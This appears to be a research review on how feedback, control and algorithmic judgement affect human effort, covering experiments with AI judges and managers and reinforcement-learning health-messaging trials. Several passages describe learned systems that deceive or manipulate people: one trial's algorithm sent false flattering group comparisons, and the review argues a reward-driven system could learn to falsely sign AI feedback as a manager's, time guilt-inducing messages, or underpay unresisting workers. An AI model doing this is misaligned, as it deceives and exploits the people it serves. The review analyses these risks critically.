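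Motivation is only one influence on how well people perform. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations and found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but more than a third of the interventions made performance worse. Neither chance nor whether the feedback was positive or negative could explain this. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback helps less as it draws attention away from the task and towards the self. If so, telling a walker that her pace drops on hills should help more than telling her that she has let herself down, even though both are criticism.

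A company can choose emotional wording separately from the news it delivers. SF Magazine's *Feedback with feeling* points out that automated feedback gives companies more control over whether their messages use emotional language. A research article with the same main title, by Erickson, Holderness and colleagues (2022), examines how such language affects individual performance and draws on Kluger and DeNisi's theory.

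The emotion shown by the person giving feedback also affects how the recipient feels. In *Negative emotions in informal feedback*, Johnson and Connelly gave 260 students a written scenario about receiving negative feedback at work. The students responded with guilt when the feedback giver showed disappointment and with anger when the giver showed anger. The paper's subtitle refers to the benefits of disappointment and the drawbacks of anger. A disappointed tone may therefore be a more useful form of pressure than an angry one for a system rewarded for output, although imagining a scenario is a weak substitute for hearing from a real boss.

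### Quantity, quality and timing

People can lose interest in a task and still do more of it. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli et al., 2014) combined 183 studies with 212,468 participants from schools, workplaces and physical activity. People with more intrinsic motivation performed better whether or not there were incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of their performance, while incentives better predicted the quantity. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance less strongly when an incentive was tied directly to performance, which fits the idea of crowding out. These are mostly associations, so they cannot by themselves establish that incentives make people do more or that interest makes them do it better.

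The timing of the measurement can reverse the result. Deci and colleagues describe a 1992 meta-analysis by Wiersma in which rewards raised performance by 0.34 while people were earning them, but lowered a measure of behaviour in a free period by 0.50. They add that other reviews had found different results for performance. In experiments with children, the loss of motivation lasted more than a week.

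Minutes walked and parcels packed measure quantity, and a system typically records them while it is still sending messages. If people respond to pressure as they do to incentives, such a system would record most of the gain and little of the loss. They may respond differently, though, because a guilt-inducing message is not a payment, and a person can ignore it without losing money.

### A game about control

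Economists study crowding out in games played for money, such as one that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld introduced in 2006. One player, the agent, starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to give to another player, the principal, who receives two units for every unit given. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to require a minimum transfer, which is 10 units in one version. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007) describe these rules in *The Hidden Costs of Control*.

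A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free and 10 units when forced, so control should always benefit the principal if all agents are selfish. The *hidden cost* of control comes from agents who would have given more than 10 voluntarily but give less when the principal imposes a minimum. Suppose that a generous agent gives 30 units if trusted but only 10 if controlled, and that the principal receives double what each agent gives. Control then gains the principal 20 units from each selfish agent and loses 40 from each generous one, so it benefits the principal overall only if more than two thirds of agents are selfish. If generous agents drop only to 25, the loss is 10 units each, and control is beneficial once more than one third are selfish. Both cases have a hidden cost, so a principal deciding whether to impose control needs to know how large that cost is.

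In Falk and Kosfeld's original experiment, the hidden costs of control outweighed its benefits. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer repeated the version with the 10-unit minimum and again found hidden costs, but smaller ones that did not cancel the benefits. Most of their principals chose to control the agent. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2011) then reported four repetitions with a total of 476 participants, using the low and medium minimums. These largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but the costs were usually too small to significantly undermine the effect of control.

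They also gave participants the original study's questionnaire, which asked how motivated people would be to work in imagined situations. The answers resembled the original ones, even though the behaviour in the game did not. To investigate this, the researchers ran the game with another 228 participants, who received a fixed fee however they played. This time, the hidden costs significantly outweighed the benefits. People may imagine that they would resent control more than they actually do, or they may really resent it but follow their self-interest when money is at stake.

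The game with a fixed fee might be the better comparison for a fitness app. A patient who skips a walk because a program nagged her loses no money, so she has no immediate reason not to act on her resentment. But she does have a reason to walk, whereas the players with a fixed fee had no similar incentive, and a minimum transfer restricts people in a way that a message cannot.

### Control in online work

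Economists have tested the effects of control on workers who did not know they were in a study. In 2018 and 2020, 693 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk took a job extracting information from photographs of lacrosse matches. They received a dollar for 20 pictures, whatever the quality of their work, and could skip any picture by declaring it unreadable. For a second set of 20, about half continued on the same terms. The rest learned that a computer would check how many pictures they skipped, and that they would get nothing if they skipped more than eight.

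Workers under the new rule skipped fewer readable pictures but made 16.8% more mistakes than they would have without it, and the number of pictures they completed correctly fell by 5.5%. An employer who counted only skipped pictures would have concluded that the rule worked, and a system rewarded for lowering that count would have learned to impose it.

Output fell by 8.7% among the workers who had been trying hardest, those who had spent longer than the median on the first set, and did not change significantly among the others. The loss also varied with difficulty. It was not significant on the easiest third of the pictures, but was 8.3% on the middle third and 20.5% on the hardest. Workers solved roughly 0.3 fewer pictures each in both the middle and hardest thirds, but the percentage loss was larger for the hardest because they had solved fewer of those to begin with. How much this costs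 an employer depends on whether the hard cases are the valuable ones.

The researchers deliberately chose a form of control that was easy to evade, since a worker could accept every picture and type nonsense. This design isolates the harm control does but leaves out most of the discipline an effective check would add. A stricter rule might well have raised output overall.

Kala and Lyons (2025), in *The Effects of Digital Surveillance and Managerial Clarity on Performance*, tested whether giving a reason for control makes it easier to accept. They grouped workers in an online labour market by earlier productivity, then randomised both whether digital surveillance was in place and whether the workers heard a justification based on that productivity. Surveillance had no significant effect on average. Workers who received no explanation produced significantly less, whether surveillance was present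 or had been removed. So people seem to object partly to not knowing why somebody has changed the terms of their work.

### What control reveals

Crowding out can also occur without any psychological need for autonomy. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole model an employer who knows something that the worker does not, such as how unpleasant a task is. If the worker tries, she succeeds with probability θ. Success is worth V to her, plus a bonus b if the employer offers one, and trying has a cost c that she can only estimate. She tries if

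θ(V + b) ≥ her estimate of c

A bonus makes the left side larger. But the employer has more reason to offer one when the task is unpleasant, because the worker has probably noticed some discouraging signs and needs persuading. A worker who understands this raises her estimate of c when she is offered a bonus.

For example, suppose that success is certain and worth 10 to the worker, and that she thinks the cost of working is equally likely to be 4 or 14. Her estimate is 9, so she would work without a bonus. Now the employer offers a bonus of 5, which convinces her that the cost is 14. She still works, because success and the bonus are together worth 15. When the bonus ends, she stops, because she would gain only 10 and still believes the cost is 14.

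Deci's puzzle experiment followed this pattern, but the explanation doesn't fit it very well, because the students had already spent a day with the puzzle and could judge whether they enjoyed it. The model is more convincing for new tasks, or for a worker's beliefs about her own ability, where a supervisor may know more than she does.

Control can send a similar signal. A principal who expects an agent to give nothing gains more from imposing a minimum than one who expects generosity, so the agent can infer low expectations from the minimum. This changes her behaviour only if she cares what the principal thinks of her, or concludes that most people in her position give little and that she may as well do the same. Economists have built models on both assumptions. Kala and Lyons's finding on explanations partly fits this account, since workers who are given a reason have less to guess. But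 removing surveillance without an explanation also lowered output, even though removing it should signal trust.

A learned policy can convey this kind of information without anyone intending it to. If a program sends stern reminders mainly to people it predicts will skip their walk, a recipient who knows this can infer the prediction from the reminder. Most recipients don't know how the program chooses, and some will guess that it rates them poorly.

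### Conditions that affect the result

The experiments used money, rules, surveillance and praise, and only some measured effort directly. Their results suggest when pressure is likely to do the most harm, and when it is likely to do the least or even help.

| Condition | Least harm, or some gain | Most harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Easy tasks | Hard or laborious tasks | The lacrosse experiment found no significant loss on easy pictures and a 20.5% loss on the hardest. |
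| Prior motivation | People with little interest in the task | People who already enjoy it or work hard at it | Deci and colleagues found losses from tangible rewards on interesting tasks but not dull ones. Motivated workers in the lacrosse experiment lost 8.7% of their output. |
| Legitimacy | Control with a stated reason | Control that begins or ends without explanation | Kala and Lyons found lower output without an explanation, in one trial. |
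| What is measured | Quantity, or the behaviour under control | Quality, or behaviour that nobody checks | Cerasoli and colleagues linked incentives to quantity and intrinsic motivation to quality. Lacrosse workers skipped less but made more errors. |
| When it is measured | While the reward or pressure lasts | After it stops | Deci's students played more on the paid day and less on the next. Most evidence on delayed effects comes from children. |

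## How people work when an algorithm judges them

Most of the control described so far came from people, and it reduced workers' effort partly because it showed that the person imposing it expected little of them. An algorithm can restrict a worker just as much, but she has less reason to take the restriction as an insult. Control by an algorithm might therefore reduce effort less than the same control by a person.

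Several experiments have compared how people work when an algorithm judges them and when a person does. In all of them, a machine rates, pays, corrects or restricts people, but nobody trained the machine on how hard those people then worked. The experiments can therefore show how people respond to algorithmic judgement, but not whether a system rewarded for their output would learn to use that response.

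### The same rule from a person or an algorithm

*Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025) describes an experiment that paired 244 workers, nearly all students, with 244 principals. In each of five rounds, a worker had 90 seconds to drag up to 50 on-screen sliders to their midpoints. Each correct slider earned the worker and the principal six euro cents each. In some rounds, the worker also had to reach a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the group, or earn nothing. For about half the pairs, the principal decided whether to impose the minimum. For the rest, an algorithm decided at random, but the workers knew only that an algorithm would decide.

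Workers placed about 29 sliders on average. They placed about 2.4 more when a human principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. A minimum imposed by the algorithm had no significant effect. The difference between the two effects was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.058). In the first round, which the researchers had committed in advance to analysing, neither minimum had a significant effect.

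Workers who faced a minimum did equally well whether a human principal or the algorithm imposed it. Workers without a minimum placed about two fewer sliders under a human principal than under the algorithm (p = 0.055), the opposite of what one would expect if workers repaid a principal's trust with effort. Human principals chose when to impose the minimum, so that part of the comparison was not randomised.

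Workers reported less motivation under a minimum requirement only when they had human principals, even though their output rose under that control. On a five-point scale, they rated their motivation at 3.39 with a minimum and 4.01 without one, while workers with the algorithm rated theirs at 3.81 and 3.83. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, too, people's answers about imagined work suggested more resentment than their behaviour did. Because human control did not reduce effort in this experiment, the results cannot show whether an algorithm would have prevented a loss of effort.

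*The impact of process automation on performance* (2025) describes an online experiment in which participants chose a level of effort instead of doing real work, and their bonus depended on reaching a threshold. They performed significantly worse when an automated process handled the bonus, even though they considered it as fair and trustworthy as the alternative. Automation could therefore reduce an employer's output without causing complaints about fairness.

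### Writing for an AI judge

A slider has a correct position, but much paid work is judged by opinion. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs of daily life. Half learned that a graduate student would judge their captions, and half that ChatGPT would. A caption earned a $1 bonus if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Because the number of bonuses was fixed, workers had no reason to adjust their effort to how lenient they thought the judge was.

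Workers with the AI judge wrote longer captions than workers with a human judge, averaging 251 characters compared with 229, but spent less time on each, 85 seconds compared with 94. They also pasted in text for 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4%. Pasting suggests outside help, possibly from a chatbot. It accounted for the difference in time but not in length.

Whether the captions written for the AI judge were worse depends on how one measures quality. ChatGPT gave them an average of 6.05 out of 9, compared with 6.32 for those written for a human. Three graduate students graded all the captions and slightly preferred the ones written for the AI, by 5.07 to 4.97, but they strongly favoured long captions. Among captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower scores to those written for the AI, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation. An employer who paid for length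 would consider the AI judge a success, and a system rewarded for the number of characters would earn more reward by using one.

The workers also rated how happy a high score from their judge made them, leaving aside the money. The average was 4.41 out of 5 for a human judge and 4.09 for ChatGPT. If praise from a machine pleases people less, a system that relies on praise has less influence than a human supervisor who uses the same words.

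*Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (Abel, Dawi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had less to gain from the task. The researchers asked 2,280 Americans to help with a good cause, and 1,491 agreed to write a message encouraging donations to a food bank. They told some that a group of people would evaluate the message and others that an AI would. They also varied whether the volunteers could earn money for a good message, and secretly timed the writing. Volunteers with human evaluators and no performance pay wrote for an average of 294 seconds.

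Across all volunteers, AI evaluation shortened writing time by about 23 seconds with performance pay and 7 seconds without it, but neither difference was significant at the 5% level. The researchers had planned to analyse committed and less committed volunteers separately. They measured commitment by asking how highly the government should prioritise food shortages, from 0 to 100, and split the group at the median of 80. AI evaluation reduced writing time among the less committed by 36 to 40 seconds, or roughly 11% to 14%, with or without performance pay. It had no detectable effect on the more committed.

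Performance pay made people write for longer, by 42 seconds with human evaluators and 26 with the AI, but it did not cancel the effect of the AI evaluator. Describing the AI as more human did not cancel it either. Some unpaid volunteers learned that the AI would look for sympathetic, emotionally impactful and relatable messages. They became much more likely to expect a reward for anecdotes and emotional language, but they did not consider the AI a better judge and did not work longer.

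A week later, the researchers told the volunteers whether their message had scored above or below the median and invited them to write a campaign slogan for no extra money. Among unpaid volunteers who got bad news, those judged by the AI spent about 13 seconds (roughly 20%) less on the slogan than those judged by people, though this estimate is on the edge of significance even at the 10% level. After good news, the difference was not significant. The pattern resembles Fong and colleagues' finding that criticism may lower motivation more when nobody delivers it in person.

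### Why the less committed lost more

Theories of crowding out predict the largest losses among the most motivated people. The lacrosse experiment found this pattern, but Abel and colleagues found the opposite.

The data support the argument that people who care enough about a cause may keep working whoever evaluates them. Committed volunteers did not rate the AI significantly more favourably than the others did, so they apparently worked just as hard despite doubting it. The researchers had also considered the opposing argument, that an impersonal evaluator might make the task feel less meaningful, and that this could matter most to those who identify with the people the charity feeds.

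Doubts about the AI's ability also explain part of the loss among the less committed. Volunteers considered the AI less fair, less transparent and, above all, less able to identify good messages. People have less reason to do good work if the grader cannot recognise it. Among the less committed volunteers without performance pay, the estimated loss fell from 41 seconds to 31 when the researchers accounted for doubts about the AI's ability. Abel and colleagues cautiously attribute the remaining three quarters to a broader demotivating effect of algorithmic oversight. The method is weak because people who had already decided to make less effort may also have rated the AI more harshly.

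The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured motivation differently. Abel and colleagues distinguish enjoyment of a task from concern for the cause it serves, but their question about government spending measures only the concern. A volunteer can care about hunger and dislike writing appeals. The lacrosse experiment counted workers as motivated if they had earlier spent longer on the same job. The comparisons differ too, because every volunteer in Abel and colleagues' experiment expected to be evaluated. Their experiment therefore compares two evaluators rather than evaluation with no evaluation. It leaves the usual prediction about motivated people mostly untested, and suggests only that commitment to a goal can keep people's effort up when they dislike the judge.

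### An AI manager that paid less

*Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI managers in the video game Minecraft. In a virtual factory, 382 experienced players each had three ten-minute attempts to make an iron pickaxe. A manager, shown as a human or robot figure, watched and rated each attempt as beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

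The researchers randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of manager. The first was a human, chosen from the players who had finished a training session first. The second was a human who saw an AI's recommendation before deciding. The third was that same AI, which rated workers by rules about how quickly they progressed towards the pickaxe. The fourth was a different AI, a decision tree trained on ratings that online workers had given to videos of the game.

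| Manager | Average pay per attempt | Perceived fairness and motivation compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | – |
| Human advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 11 cents | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40% less than human managers, yet its workers did not report significantly less motivation or a less fair evaluation. To explain this, Dong and colleagues compared each rating with the estimate workers had given of their own skill before the first attempt. Under human managers, workers considered a rating much less fair when it fell below their estimate than when it matched or exceeded it. Under the rule-based AI, these differences were less than half as large. Workers with any kind of manager tended to be more motivated in the next round if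 they had considered the last rating fair, so a disappointing rating from the AI did less damage to motivation.

The researchers call this a muted emotional response. They suggest that people see an algorithm as objective and without intentions, so they are less likely to take a low rating as disrespect. Results from the group with AI-advised human managers support this explanation. The AI helped produce these workers' ratings, but a human delivered them, and the workers' sense of fairness again depended on whether the rating met their expectations. However, the researchers inferred the emotion from fairness scores and did not measure anger or hurt directly. They also measured motivation with a questionnaire on enjoyment, effort, pressure and choice, so the finding is about how people felt about the work, not how much they produced.

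Workers may also have had less to resent than a 40% pay cut suggests. No worker saw what the other managers paid. The rule-based AI rated 88% of attempts as intermediate, and 61% of workers had described themselves that way, so many got the rating they expected. The AI was much less likely than human managers to rate people above their own estimate, but not significantly more likely to rate them below it. Few people protest about missing a higher rating they didn't know they could have had. The pay difference was also small, at 33 cents over three attempts, while everyone received $7.80 for taking part.

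The decision-tree AI downgraded workers more often than human managers did, and the workers' sense of fairness and motivation fell. So people can resent a machine's judgment if it is harsh enough, or perhaps if its reasoning seems wrong. Dong and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They also did not establish that the two AIs affected motivation differently. Motivation fell by an estimated 0.07 under the rule-based AI (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.05) and by 0.14 under the decision tree (from a loss of 0.01 to a loss of 0.26), and the two intervals largely overlap.

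This muted reaction did not appear among the volunteers who wrote for the food bank, some of whom worked less for an AI. This may be because people accept a machine's judgement more readily when the task has a visible standard. Progress towards a pickaxe is easy to count, while the appeal of a fundraising message is a matter of taste. No experiment here varied the task to test this explanation.

### Anger as a restraint

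Workers' resentment gives employers a reason to treat them fairly, because workers who feel cheated may complain, slow down, quit or organise, and each of these hurts the employer. Suppose a company cuts pay by 11 cents per task, the difference between the human managers and the rule-based AI in Minecraft. If resentful workers then produce 15 cents less per task, the company loses 4 cents and should reverse the cut. If they feel no resentment and work as before, the company keeps all 11 cents and has an incentive to try a larger cut.

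Dong and colleagues call this "silent exploitation". People are still paid less, but when they aren't angry about it, they don't resist. This does not require an AI with the goal of exploiting anyone. The designers of the rule-based AI had even fitted it to the distribution of human managers' ratings, and it still paid less. The same would apply to a system trained to raise output. Unfair treatment would lower its reward only if people responded in ways that reduced output, so if they did nothing, training would not discourage the treatment.

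Real workplaces also have restraints that the Minecraft experiment lacked. Its workers could not talk to one another, and it lasted about 40 minutes. Employees who compare payslips over several months may discover a difference that none of them noticed alone. Dong and colleagues also cite research on real workplaces in which people managed by algorithms have gamed the system, disengaged or resisted collectively.

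### When hiding the machine pays

In these experiments, people knew who or what was judging them. In *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an employer lies about it. A large financial company in Asia randomly divided 265 recently hired call-centre workers into four groups for a month. Each worker made 100 calls a day to persuade people to pay overdue loans. Every day, they received an email that highlighted mistakes in the previous day's calls and recommended better wording. Either an AI or an experienced manager had written the feedback, and the email named either the AI or a manager as its source, falsely for about half the workers.

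The table gives the average amount that workers in each group collected per day, in local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Email named the AI | Email named a manager |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 |

Workers who received feedback written by the AI collected 12.9% more than those whose feedback came from managers. The AI identified about 24 mistakes per email, compared with 11 for managers, and suggested more corrections for each. But workers who believed the feedback came from the AI collected 5.4% less than those who believed it came from a manager, regardless of who had written it. In a survey afterwards, they reported less trust in the feedback and more fear that AI would replace them. The drop in collections was significant only among workers who had been at the company for three months or less.

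Tong and colleagues treat both reactions as misperceptions, since the feedback was better and the company planned to help its workers, not replace them. But the fear was reasonable, as their own paper cites a report that a quarter of call-centre operators were considering AI to replace human agents. Workers who had just been misled about who was coaching them would also have had some grounds for distrust if they had known.

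Workers who received the AI's feedback under its own name collected 6.9% more than those who received managers' feedback under the managers' name. Falsely attributing the AI's feedback to managers raised collections by a further 6%. A company that judged the system only by money collected would therefore use the AI and sign its emails with a manager's title. A learning system rewarded for money collected would have the same incentive to deceive if it could choose the signature. It could learn to do this without any concept of deception, given enough data to detect that one signature preceded better results.

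The benefit might not last. The experiment ran for a month, and company policy forbade workers from sharing their feedback with colleagues, so they were less likely to discover that it came from an AI. Tong and colleagues did not test what happens when workers find out. They recommend that companies explain the purpose and limits of the AI, and that laws requiring disclosure come with retraining and other measures to address workers' fears. They also suggest that managers could deliver AI-written feedback. If the managers do not mention the AI, this would keep some of the benefit of concealment without an outright lie.

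Employers do not always benefit from hiding the algorithm. The call-centre results suggest hiding it when it offers help, because people learn more from a source they trust. The Minecraft results suggest that an employer might prefer to disclose it when it gives a low rating, because people then take the rating less personally. A company could put a manager's name on the coaching and an algorithm's name on the pay decision. A system that learned which sender worked best for each kind of message could arrive at the same arrangement.

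## Learning systems that send messages to make people more active

Some health programs learn from how hard people work, which none of the machines in those experiments did. They send people messages about their exercise or medication and are rewarded based on what those people do next. These programs are the clearest real cases of a system that is rewarded for human effort and chooses what people hear about themselves.

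### The daily loop

These programs follow the same daily loop as the diabetes program. A model predicts how active a person would be after each possible message, the program picks a message with some randomness, and the person's activity over the next day becomes the reward.

The randomness can take several forms. Yom-Tov and colleagues used Boltzmann sampling, which gives every message a chance that grows with its predicted reward. In the standard version, if y₁, y₂ and so on are the predicted rewards,

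probability of sending message 1 = exp(y₁/T) / [exp(y₁/T) + exp(y₂/T) + …]

A high T makes the choice nearly random, while a low T makes the program almost always send the message with the best prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a patient will walk 1.2 times as long as the day before if praised, just as long after no message, and 0.9 times as long after either of two other messages. With T at 0.5, the program would send praise on 36% of days, nothing on 24%, and each of the other messages on 20%.

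### Praise, criticism and an imaginary group

Yom-Tov and colleagues recruited 27 patients with type 2 diabetes who did no regular exercise. Seven of them, the control group, got the same reminder every week. The other 20 got daily messages. For the first three months, a fixed rule chose these messages, sending criticism more often the further a patient had fallen behind. After that, the learning algorithm chose them.

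The critical message told patients that they needed to exercise to reach their goals. Both kinds of praise began with the actual percentage of the weekly goal that the patient had achieved, but the rest of the message did not have to be true. The researchers set no limits on which message the algorithm could send to whom, because they wanted it to learn freely. A patient who had already met the goal could get the critical message, and one who had not walked at all could read that they had achieved 0% of their goal, that this was in accordance with their plan, and that they should keep up the good work.

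The message that raised activity most was a false, flattering comparison with the patient's group. Activity fell the day after criticism and the day after praise for keeping to the plan. A reward for walking therefore favoured flattery over criticism in this study.

The order of the messages seemed to matter too. Criticism was associated with an increase in activity if praise for keeping to the plan followed it the next day, and the false comparison was associated with smaller gains when patients got it day after day. A program that plans only one day ahead could learn from this to send praise after criticism. A program that plans two days ahead could learn to criticise someone so that the next day's praise would work better. The one-day program would not learn this, because the criticism itself lowers the reward it is trained to raise.

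The researchers sorted patients into three clusters by how their activity changed after each option. Five patients, mostly men, responded well, especially to praise. Nine responded weakly. The remaining four walked less after every kind of message. Sending those four nothing would presumably have been best, but the program chose each of its three messages with a probability above 10%, so it would still have messaged them on at least 30% of days.

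These results come from very few people. The clustering method divides patients into as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even if the differences between them are noise. The algorithm chose the sequences of messages rather than assigning them at random. The reward was the ratio of one day's walking to the previous day's, which tends to rise after a lazy day and fall after an energetic one, whatever message is sent in between. Because the previous day's walking was one of the model's inputs, it is hard to conclude much from the model's ability to predict about 43% of the variation in the reward.

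Patients' activity increased over time under the learned policy, while it fell slightly under the fixed rule and in the control group. But the learned policy came later in the study than the fixed rule, and the control group's messages differed in frequency as well as content. The patients' own accounts are mixed. Of those who received personalised messages, 80% said the messages had helped them exercise more often, and nobody in the control group said so. Yet only 56% of the first group said they had become more active, compared with 67% of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

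### What a larger trial learned to send

Elad Yom-Tov also worked on a larger trial, DIAMANTE, which Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*. The trial followed 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression for 24 weeks. A control group received only a weekly question about their mood. A second group also got daily feedback on their steps and a daily motivational message, both picked at random. For the third, adaptive group, a learning algorithm picked the type of each message and the time of day.

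This algorithm explored by Thompson sampling. For each choice, it randomly drew one set of message effects that was plausible given the data so far, then sent whatever would be best if that set were correct. It therefore occasionally sent messages whose effects were uncertain, until it had enough data to estimate them well.

The feedback came from the patient's real step count, so the algorithm could not send a made-up comparison. The table gives the percentage of occasions on which each group got each option.

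| Option | Random choice | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback** | | |
| None | 19.5 | 6.0 |
| Whether the patient reached the goal | 19.9 | 20.8 |
| Steps walked yesterday | 20.5 | 28.1 |
| Whether the patient walked more or less | 19.7 | 25.6 |
| Steps walked, with a motivational comment | 20.4 | 19.5 |
| **Motivational message** | | |
| None | 24.3 | 9.3 |
| Benefits of walking for body and mind | 24.8 | 37.2 |
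| Building confidence | 25.6 | 19.3 |
| Opportunities to walk | 25.2 | 34.2 |

The algorithm mostly stopped choosing to send nothing, which alone would raise the share of every type of message. But it also changed which messages it sent. Among the motivational messages, those meant to build confidence ("You have made changes to improve your health before, you can do it again") fell from 34% under random choice to 21%, replaced by health facts and suggestions of places to walk. For feedback, the share of plain step counts rose, but the share of step counts with "Great job!" or a similar comment did not. If anything, the reward for steps moved this program away from messages aimed at how people feel about themselves.

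However, these percentages show what the algorithm chose, not how well each message worked. A bandit algorithm can settle on an option partly through early luck, and Aguilera and colleagues left it to later research to determine which categories changed behaviour.

Daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group, compared with 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the control group. Random messages apparently worked no better than a weekly question, so the gain seems to come from choosing messages well. However, the adaptive group started lower. The researchers' statistical model estimated that it began at 3,197 steps a day, against 3,698 for the random group and 3,480 for the control group. Adding each group's estimated gain gives 3,803, 3,757 and 3,616 steps at the end, so most of the adaptive group's increase brought it level with the others. The differences at the start were not statistically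 significant, but people who begin unusually low tend to rise anyway, and this may account for some of the 19%.

### Fear and family in messages about medication

A third trial tried to get people to take their medication rather than walk more. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, gave 60 people with diabetes electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. Half the patients got daily texts from a set of 128. An algorithm chose each text's features, such as whether it stressed the benefits of taking the medicine or the consequences of not taking it, and whether it mentioned loved ones. The algorithm's reward was the share of the day's doses that the patient took.

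This menu came closer to emotional pressure than DIAMANTE's. A text about the consequences of missing a dose can frighten people, and one about loved ones can make them feel guilty. Over six months, the algorithm sent fewer negative texts, more positive ones, and more that mentioned loved ones.

The trial's figures don't support the conclusion that the algorithm learned that fear is ineffective. Patients took 81% of their doses on days with a negative text and 76% on days with a positive one, and they took the highest share when negative texts came two days in a row. Neither comparison is a fair test, because the algorithm chose who got which text and may have sent the negative ones to patients who were already taking their doses reliably. Lauffenburger and colleagues suggest that patients differ in what they respond to and that the order of the texts matters.

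Patients who received texts took 74.3% of their doses, and those who didn't took 67.7%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 27.1. The control group got no motivational texts, so the trial can't separate the benefit of the system's learning from the benefit of being reminded.

### Thousands of Fitbit users

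The best test of what the learning adds is a trial by Google, which makes the Fitbit activity tracker. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users for 60 days and had enough data to analyse 7,711. One group got no extra messages. Three other groups got one message a day from the same library of about 155. For the first, messages were chosen at random; for the second, by a fixed rule based on a survey of what stopped each person exercising; and for the third, by a learning algorithm. The algorithm's reward was the number of steps the person took in the next 24 hours, relative to their past step count.

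In the first month, the learning algorithm's group gained 296 more daily steps than the group without messages and 218 more than the group with random messages. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance as the main test, the advantage was 210 steps over no messages and 147 over random messages, and the latter difference was no longer statistically significant. Lee and colleagues suggest that the algorithm had learned to prompt immediate activity because its reward did not account for whether people kept up the habit.

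The algorithm came to favour messages about people's ability to exercise. Users also liked these best, giving a thumbs-up to 90% of the ones they rated. So in this trial, rewarding the algorithm for steps led it to roughly the messages users preferred. There is also no sign that the messages drove people away, since withdrawals were highest in the group that got none.

Effects of this size seem typical of messages sent on a large scale. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes an algorithmic system that sent 1.12 million health messages in 12 weeks. In one group of participants, people who got the messages walked 6.2% more than people who did not. In another group, the difference was 1.9%. An algorithm needs data on a great many people to learn much from such small gains.

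### What the menu allows

All these algorithms had a similar reward, but only the one used by Yom-Tov and colleagues sent people a made-up comparison with others, because only its set of messages included one. That message happened to increase walking, so the reward favored sending it. DIAMANTE's reward would also have favored such a message, but its algorithm had none to send.

The algorithms also had less freedom than the size of the menus suggests. In the Fitbit trial, the algorithm chose one of six themes and one of two delivery times, and the software then drew a message from that theme at random. If a single message had shamed people into walking, the algorithm could have learned that the message's theme did well, but not which message was responsible. DIAMANTE and the medication trial worked much the same way.

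Restricting an algorithm to a menu of true messages is an obvious safeguard, but it could still manipulate people through timing, for instance by learning to mention missed goals only on the days when doing so upsets a patient most and makes them walk furthest. The restriction also limits what the trials can show about incentives. The algorithms in DIAMANTE and the Fitbit trial did not learn to make people feel guilty, but this is weak evidence about what a reward for steps encourages, because they had hardly any means of doing it.

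### When a language model writes the messages

A language model removes most of these limits because it can write almost anything. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) combined a bandit with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in a 30-day trial with 54 people. On some days, the bandit chose one of four types of message and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the text. On others, GPT-4 Turbo both chose the type and wrote the text, or people got a fixed template.

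The four types of message encouraged users to track their activity, described the benefits of exercise, described the harms of inactivity, or compared users with others. For the comparisons, the researchers gave the model an example to follow: "Many others in your group are meeting their walking goals". They also told it not to make assumptions that the data did not support. But the data covered only the user, including a score for how strongly other people's encouragement affected them and a note about their day. It included nothing about a group, so a model that followed the example would have had to make the claim up, much as Yom-Tov's team had done eight years earlier.

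The reward here was people's rating, from 1 to 5, of how acceptable or useful they found the message, not how far they walked. Messages from the language model averaged about 3.8 and templates about 2.7, though the templates were much shorter. Messages about benefits scored best, at 3.74, and messages about the downsides of inactivity scored worst, at 2.93. A bandit with this reward would learn to avoid warnings even if they got people walking.

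The ratings trained only the bandit. GPT-4 Turbo itself did not change, so a sentence that worked by making somebody feel guilty could not become more frequent because it had worked. The same is true of other recent trials, in which researchers designed the chatbot's manner and then measured what it did:

- Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, gave 13 people three exercise coaches that differed only in how much empathy they expressed. People could hardly tell them apart and often rated the one without empathy as more engaging and useful, but the more empathetic versions went with larger increases in steps.
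- Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, compared an exercise app that included a language-model coach with the same app without one, among 54 people over four weeks. Both groups became more active, with no clear advantage for the coach. People with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves about missed goals.

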